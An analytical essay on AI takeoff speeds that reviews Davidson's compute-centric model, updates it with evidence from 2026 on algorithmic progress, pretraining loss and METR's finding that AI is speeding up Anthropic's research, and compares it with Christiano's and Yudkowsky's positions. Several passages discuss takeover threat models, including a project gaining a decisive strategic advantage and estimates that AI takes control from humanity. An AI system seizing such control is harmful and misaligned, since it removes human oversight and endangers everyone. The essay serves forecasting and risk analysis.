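The rate of algorithmic progress Davidson assumed now looks too slow. He followed Bio Anchors in assuming that algorithmic efficiency for training AGI doubled only every 2.5 years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given performance falls in language models. Epoch AI estimates that it halves every 8 months, while an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei implies 6 months and one by Gundlach and colleagues implies about 7½.

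A halving time of 6 to 8 months is a growth rate of roughly 104% to 139% a year, while Davidson used 31% even after wake-up. With these higher rates and his other rates unchanged, his simple calculation gives 0.66 to 0.81 OOMs a year once the largest run's share has stopped rising. Three OOMs then take about four to five years instead of eight, before counting any help from AI. However, Davidson deliberately halved the rate he found in image recognition, and halving the new rates too gives six to seven years. The new estimates also come from a period of fast-growing investment, so they do not show that each doubling of research achieves more than he assumed.

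In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*), which bears more directly on effective compute. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, and both more computation and better algorithms reduce it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of 13 models on OpenAI's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

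This does not necessarily mean that AI was speeding up the research. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. On that account, the steep fall partly reflects catching up and will not last.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models useful. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the RL stage, which comes after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Davidson counts every algorithmic improvement as extra effective compute, so in his terms o3 is a gain in effective compute that the loss data do not show.

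### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on the model's central feedback comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4.

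Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

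The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the earlier speed-up, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from RL a year later. In both cases, progress was roughly steady before and after the change, which looks more like a one-time increase in speed than a feedback loop. This is a plausible reading of the public scores, though it cannot account for evidence that only METR has seen.

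If METR is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall growth to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as their labour, tripling the pace takes nine (3²) times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, but she raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

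She stresses that this is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside, which is different from giving each one a team of ten. The difference matters for the third input on Davidson's list, because a penalty for adding researchers may not apply to making the existing ones faster.

Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This figure covers work that Claude does under human supervision at one AI company, so it doesn't show that AI has passed Davidson's 20% mark, which covers what AI could readily automate across the whole economy.

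Davidson's separate measure for research is a closer match, but it includes chip design and counts what AI could do, whereas Anthropic counts what Claude does. By his formula, the measures are far apart: automating 26% of research tasks would multiply research output by between 1.4 and 2.5, and a tenfold increase would require automating between 54% and 90%. Cotra's estimate and Anthropic's can both be right if Claude contributes a lot to work that people still lead.

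### Davidson's revised view

Davidson (2026) responded to METR's findings on 12 November 2026 in *Updates from METR report*. He now strongly favours shorter timelines, because AI is better at AI research than he had realised and is improving faster. He moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating after AI has taken over the research. Such an explosion depends on a feedback loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort and so produces more capable AI.

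Davidson thinks capability gains add much more labour than he used to believe, but he is less sure how much that labour achieves without more chips. Progress had roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in computing power, and he takes this to rule out the strongest bottleneck views held by economists. Chips could still become a bottleneck later, which he had always found more plausible. He also thinks research effort produces slightly more progress than he had assumed, partly because reinforcement learning made progress easier.

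This partly answers nostalgebraist. Davidson argues that if AI labour did not cause the speed-up, research must have become more productive, which also strengthens the loop. But a one-time gain from RL would not provide the lasting increase in productivity that the loop needs.

He calls the evidence for accelerating progress far from overwhelming. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, seems more confident than he is that progress will accelerate. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, and he does not think the world could handle that pace.

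Two weeks later, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) questioned treating better algorithms as a simple multiplier of compute, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Some past progress credited to researchers would then have come from larger runs, and AIs working with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat it. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, because companies seem to measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

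## Comparing the result with Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about several separate questions, so Davidson's view can't be placed at a single point between theirs. Before Davidson's report came out, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, summarised Christiano's and Yudkowsky's positions on four of these questions. The table adds Davidson's answers.

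| Question | Christiano | Davidson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI's abilities jump around the human level? | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Will AI improve AI until progress is almost vertical? | Yes | More likely than not | Yes |
| Will world output go through fast doublings on the way? | Yes | Probably | No |
| Will many projects have comparable AI? | Yes | Not modelled | No |

Davidson, Christiano and Yudkowsky all expect some kind of intelligence explosion, so Davidson's view does not fall between the other two on that question. The simulation cannot show whether one project would pull ahead of the others, because it has a single world economy and a single largest training run. However, Davidson argues in *Takeoff speeds report* that a faster takeoff leaves less time for progress to spread. That makes it more likely that one group gets a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's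 term for a lead large enough to take over the world.

### Continuity

Davidson agrees with Christiano that takeoff will probably be continuous. He thinks Christiano's 2018 post argues for this well, and he puts the probability of a substantial jump around the human level at only about 6%. The simulation is not evidence for this view, because it assumes that AI improves smoothly as effective compute grows. The 6% is a separate judgement, which Davidson says was not the main focus of his research.

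It is less clear that Yudkowsky expects a discontinuous takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, discussing a simpler takeoff simulation of his own, objected to the idea that Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect discontinuities, and said he disagreed with Christiano on this point. Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's reactor supports Kokotajlo's reading, since a chain reaction grows continuously, however quickly it doubles.

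Some of the confusion comes from definitions. Davidson measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* uses "discontinuity" for any very large and sudden gain that the earlier trend would not have predicted, and gives an example where whether there is a discontinuity depends on what one measures. Suppose that ten times as much compute takes a language model from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on some test. The error rate has fallen tenfold, exactly on trend, but the model's abilities have jumped, because the first model can do little more than write news articles, while the second can plan a year ahead and run a company.

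Davidson's model can represent part of what people call Yudkowsky's discontinuity as a narrow effective FLOP gap, without any discontinuity. The simulation runs with a small gap therefore already include that part.

### Duration

Christiano argued that takeoff would be continuous and slow. Davidson agrees that it would be continuous but replies that it "may yet be very fast". He made the same point in the title of a May 2023 forum post, *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. Davidson added numbers to a distinction that *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* had already drawn between discontinuous progress and progress that is fast but continuous.

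Leaving aside jumps that the model cannot represent, Davidson puts the probability of a takeoff in less than a year at about 15%, and in less than five years at about 60%. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expects the effective compute of the largest training run to grow more than fivefold each year during takeoff, and says it could grow 100-fold. A 10,000-fold gap in effective compute would take 5.7 years to cross at exactly fivefold growth a year, and two years at 100-fold.

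Davidson also argues against a takeoff lasting decades. Such a takeoff would require AI to add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy decades before AGI, even though AGI is not extremely hard to train. He argues that AI that valuable would attract enormous investment and speed up research, so training runs would grow quickly and, if AGI needs only a moderate amount of compute, reach that amount within about ten years. He found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years out of the model unless training AGI takes at least 10³⁸ FLOP. This counts against a very gradual transition, but not against Christiano's view, since he expected several strange years.

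Davidson says that Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* never argued that takeoff would take weeks rather than years, so it does not contradict Davidson's three-year median. He describes his own report as one way to quantify that paper's argument, using data on the returns to research and on how ability grows with compute. That seems fair. The paper explains what the speed of an explosion depends on, and Yudkowsky's later prediction that world output will stay on trend until the world ends does not address how long AI takes to get from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks. Neither Christiano's nor Yudkowsky's argument gives an estimate for that interval, so three years is not halfway between two rival estimates.

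Davidson's description of the last part of takeoff sounds closer to Yudkowsky's view than the model's median suggests. In a 2023 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he imagined AI making AI researchers about five times as productive and, soon afterwards, doing everything that staff at OpenAI and DeepMind do on a computer. He considered a 1,000-fold improvement in a year a conservative default from then on, unless developers coordinate to slow down. He put the chance that AI takes control from humanity by 2070 at close to 20%, up from a little over 10% a year earlier.

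### Christiano's test

Christiano defines slow takeoff as a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, which allows a more exact comparison. Davidson gives the median doubling time of world output at four dates in the simulation. Dividing ln 2 (about 0.693) by each doubling time gives a continuously compounded growth rate.

| Years before full automation | Median doubling time | Growth rate a year |
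|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3.3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8.3% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 29% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 99% |

To fill in the years between, assume that the growth rate rises exponentially from each row to the next, and that after the last row it keeps rising as fast as it did over the previous year. If the rate rises from g₁ to g₂ over t years, then

ln(final output ÷ initial output) = t × (g₂ − g₁) ÷ ln(g₂ ÷ g₁)

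Output has doubled when this reaches 0.693. Between two years and one year before full automation it reaches only 0.57, so the first one-year doubling starts slightly later. It runs from 1.84 to 0.84 years before full automation. The four years leading up to it start 5.84 years before full automation, and the formula gives these amounts for their three parts:

- 5.84 to 5 years before: 0.064
- 5 to 2 years before: 0.494
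- 2 to 1.84 years before: 0.051

The total is 0.609, so output grows by a factor of e^0.609, or about 1.84, in four years. That is just short of doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. Drawing straight lines between the growth rates instead gives a factor of 1.92, which is still short. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. On the median figures, that doesn't happen either, because output grows only about 1.7-fold.

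However, "before" could mean only that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling does. On that reading the takeoff is slow, because output completes its first four-year doubling about three months after the one-year doubling starts and nine months before it ends.

A result this close should not carry much weight. Davidson calculated each quantity's median separately, so the four doubling times need not come from the same run. It is better to apply the test to each run and count the results. Davidson says the simulation does this using Christiano's 2018 definitions, and *Monte Carlo analysis* gives a 74% probability of slow takeoff and 26% of fast takeoff.

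Christiano has put about 30% on world output doubling in one year without first doubling over a four-year period. The simulation gives almost the same probability on this test, which he designed.

Davidson himself expected a somewhat faster takeoff than Christiano did. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that each doubling would take about half as long as the one before. Davidson expected a couple of doublings to take only a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and the ratio between successive doubling times to then settle at slightly less than two. His best guess therefore just reaches his own threshold for a fast takeoff. He also put the probability of a ratio above eight at more than 20%, but found it plausible that every ratio would stay below two.

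All these output figures assume that companies put AI to work without delay. Davidson says this strongly suggests that the simulated growth rates are too high. If weak AI takes longer to deploy than strong AI, the early doublings may never happen. He expects a gap many years shorter than the simulated one between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to the economy and AI that could kill everyone if it wanted to. He thinks the gap could even be negative, meaning that the dangerous AI comes first. His prediction about output would then be close to Yudkowsky's, even though his model agrees with Christiano's.

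Kokotajlo's argument against measuring takeoff by output makes the same problem worse for Christiano's test, because even in a slow takeoff on Christiano's definition, the warning could come too late. In the discussion beneath *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo picked 1700 as the moment when growth first seemed to be taking off, and said the point of no return had already passed by then.

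### New paradigms and the chimpanzee argument

Yudkowsky's side objects that someone might discover a kind of AI that works much better than deep learning, making it irrelevant how much compute deep learning needs to reach AGI. Changing the model's inputs cannot address this objection. The best-known reason to expect such a discovery is the step from chimpanzees to humans. As Scott Alexander summarises the argument, a long series of primates differed mainly in how well they used sharp sticks, and then one of them could build nuclear weapons and travel to the moon.

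Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for engineering ability. Large improvements were available all along, and our ancestors picked up many of them at once when circumstances changed. But AI companies try to make each system useful, so they should pick up such improvements as they go.

In the discussion beneath *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the researcher Richard Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys, always selecting those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Ngo thought Christiano would expect progress to be much smoother than it was for humans. Ngo himself leaned slightly towards expecting it to be about as smooth as it was for humans. He chose monkeys rather than chimpanzees because chimpanzees may already be so close to a sharp change that selecting for civilisation could not smooth it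 out.

Davidson tried to strengthen Yudkowsky's argument by imagining that evolution had been selecting for speed all along. It produces cheetahs and falcons, and then, by a freak coincidence, humans, who run slowly but invent cars and rockets. Christiano's reply does not work in this case, because speed was the target from the beginning and the jump in speed still happened.

This moved Davidson a little. He judged the evidence two to three times as likely in a world where a new technique can improve AI by orders of magnitude within a few months. That would raise a starting probability of 3% to between 6% and 8.5%. One reason he didn't go further was that nobody has watched evolution select for speed in this way, and even if they had, it would be one example. He found it more convincing that AI research does not consist of one enormous training run. If it did, evolution would be a much better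 analogy.

He also treats the chimpanzee comparison as evidence about the effective FLOP gap. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model three times as large takes about ten times as much compute to train. If chimpanzees could not do 20% of cognitive tasks even after evolving for that purpose, the gap might be only one order of magnitude. Davidson expects human spending to increase effective compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. At that rate, crossing the gap would take about 17 months, not counting any help from AI.

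A simpler model that puts intelligence on one scale gives a takeoff of about six months to two years. Davidson includes it in his strongest case for a fast takeoff but does not adopt it, because he thinks AI's abilities are too uneven for a single scale.

Alexander doubted that a new paradigm belongs in the FLOP gap. He argued that a better method could need less compute than current AI, and that someone clever enough might think of it at any time, whatever the size of the largest training run. He concluded that Davidson had mostly assumed the problem away, and that people who expect a new paradigm will not like the model. He is right, because the simulation can represent a very steep version of current progress but does not estimate how likely someone is to replace deep learning. A critic can therefore accept every equation in it and still expect an abrupt takeoff.

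### How other forecasters have used the model

Alexander begins his review of the report by retracting the name "slow takeoff", which he used to give forecasts like Davidson's. He compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. He describes two schools of thought. One, at Open Philanthropy, expects a gradual takeoff with many competing AI developers, which humanity might survive. The other, at Yudkowsky's institute, expects a sudden catastrophe caused by a single AI. He sees Davidson as working out the details of the Open Philanthropy view, not as standing between the two.

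niplav (2024), in *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*, treated speed and continuity as separate axes and placed Davidson's median as "quite fast" but not very discontinuous. That is a more useful description than "middle", since it locates the forecast on both questions.

When Davidson announced the model, Kokotajlo welcomed it as the best available, then changed its inputs to match his own expectations. He lowered the AGI training requirement from 10³⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the gap from 10,000 to 100. He also made each doubling of cumulative research spending double algorithmic efficiency 2.5 times instead of 1.25. With these settings, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress runs away in mid-2028. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 is fairly close to the 32% figure, although it measures something different.

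The same equations therefore produce a much earlier explosion if we assume AGI is easier to build. "Middle position" describes Davidson's choice of inputs, if anything.

A later forum post, *Takeoff speeds update*, put newer data on algorithms and training compute into the model. Effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original version. The updated model predicts full automation of the economy around 2030 instead of 2040. Without any further acceleration, a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute takes 3.7 years to cross at the newer rate and ten years at the original one. *Takeoff speeds update* concludes that takeoff will probably be slow from current AI to AGI and fast from AGI to superintelligence, so a comparison with Christiano's or Yudkowsky's views has to specify the stage.

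### Yudkowsky's criticism of Open Philanthropy

Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave Davidson feedback, but neither seems to have published an assessment of the finished model. In December 2025, Yudkowsky published a broad attack on Open Philanthropy's forecasting, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He argues that the organisation and the wider effective altruism movement overestimated the time until AGI and underestimated the risk of catastrophe, and that these beliefs controlled funding. He asks for evidence to the contrary from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

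His two examples are Cotra's Bio Anchors, with its median of about 30 years to AGI, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He accuses Carlsmith of dividing the catastrophe into many stages and multiplying their probabilities, which he considers fallacious. He does not mention Davidson's model.

A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* noted that Davidson's report appeared two months after ChatGPT, but suggested that its main arguments and conclusions were older, since such investigations at Open Philanthropy took more than a year and went through a long expert review. That is a reasonable guess about what one employee thought, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's question of whether people with such views had power over funding. He had said in advance that tolerance of dissent would not impress him.

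Yudkowsky's attack on Bio Anchors still matters for the model, because Davidson based his AGI training requirement on that report. Yudkowsky calls biologically anchored forecasts "facially absurd". Others in the discussion disagreed, and one replied that Cotra's median forecast of around 2050 for transformative AI was still reasonable.

If Yudkowsky is right that the compute requirement was far too high, the model still applies but gives a shorter takeoff. With a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, Davidson's own probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year rises from about 25% to about 40%.
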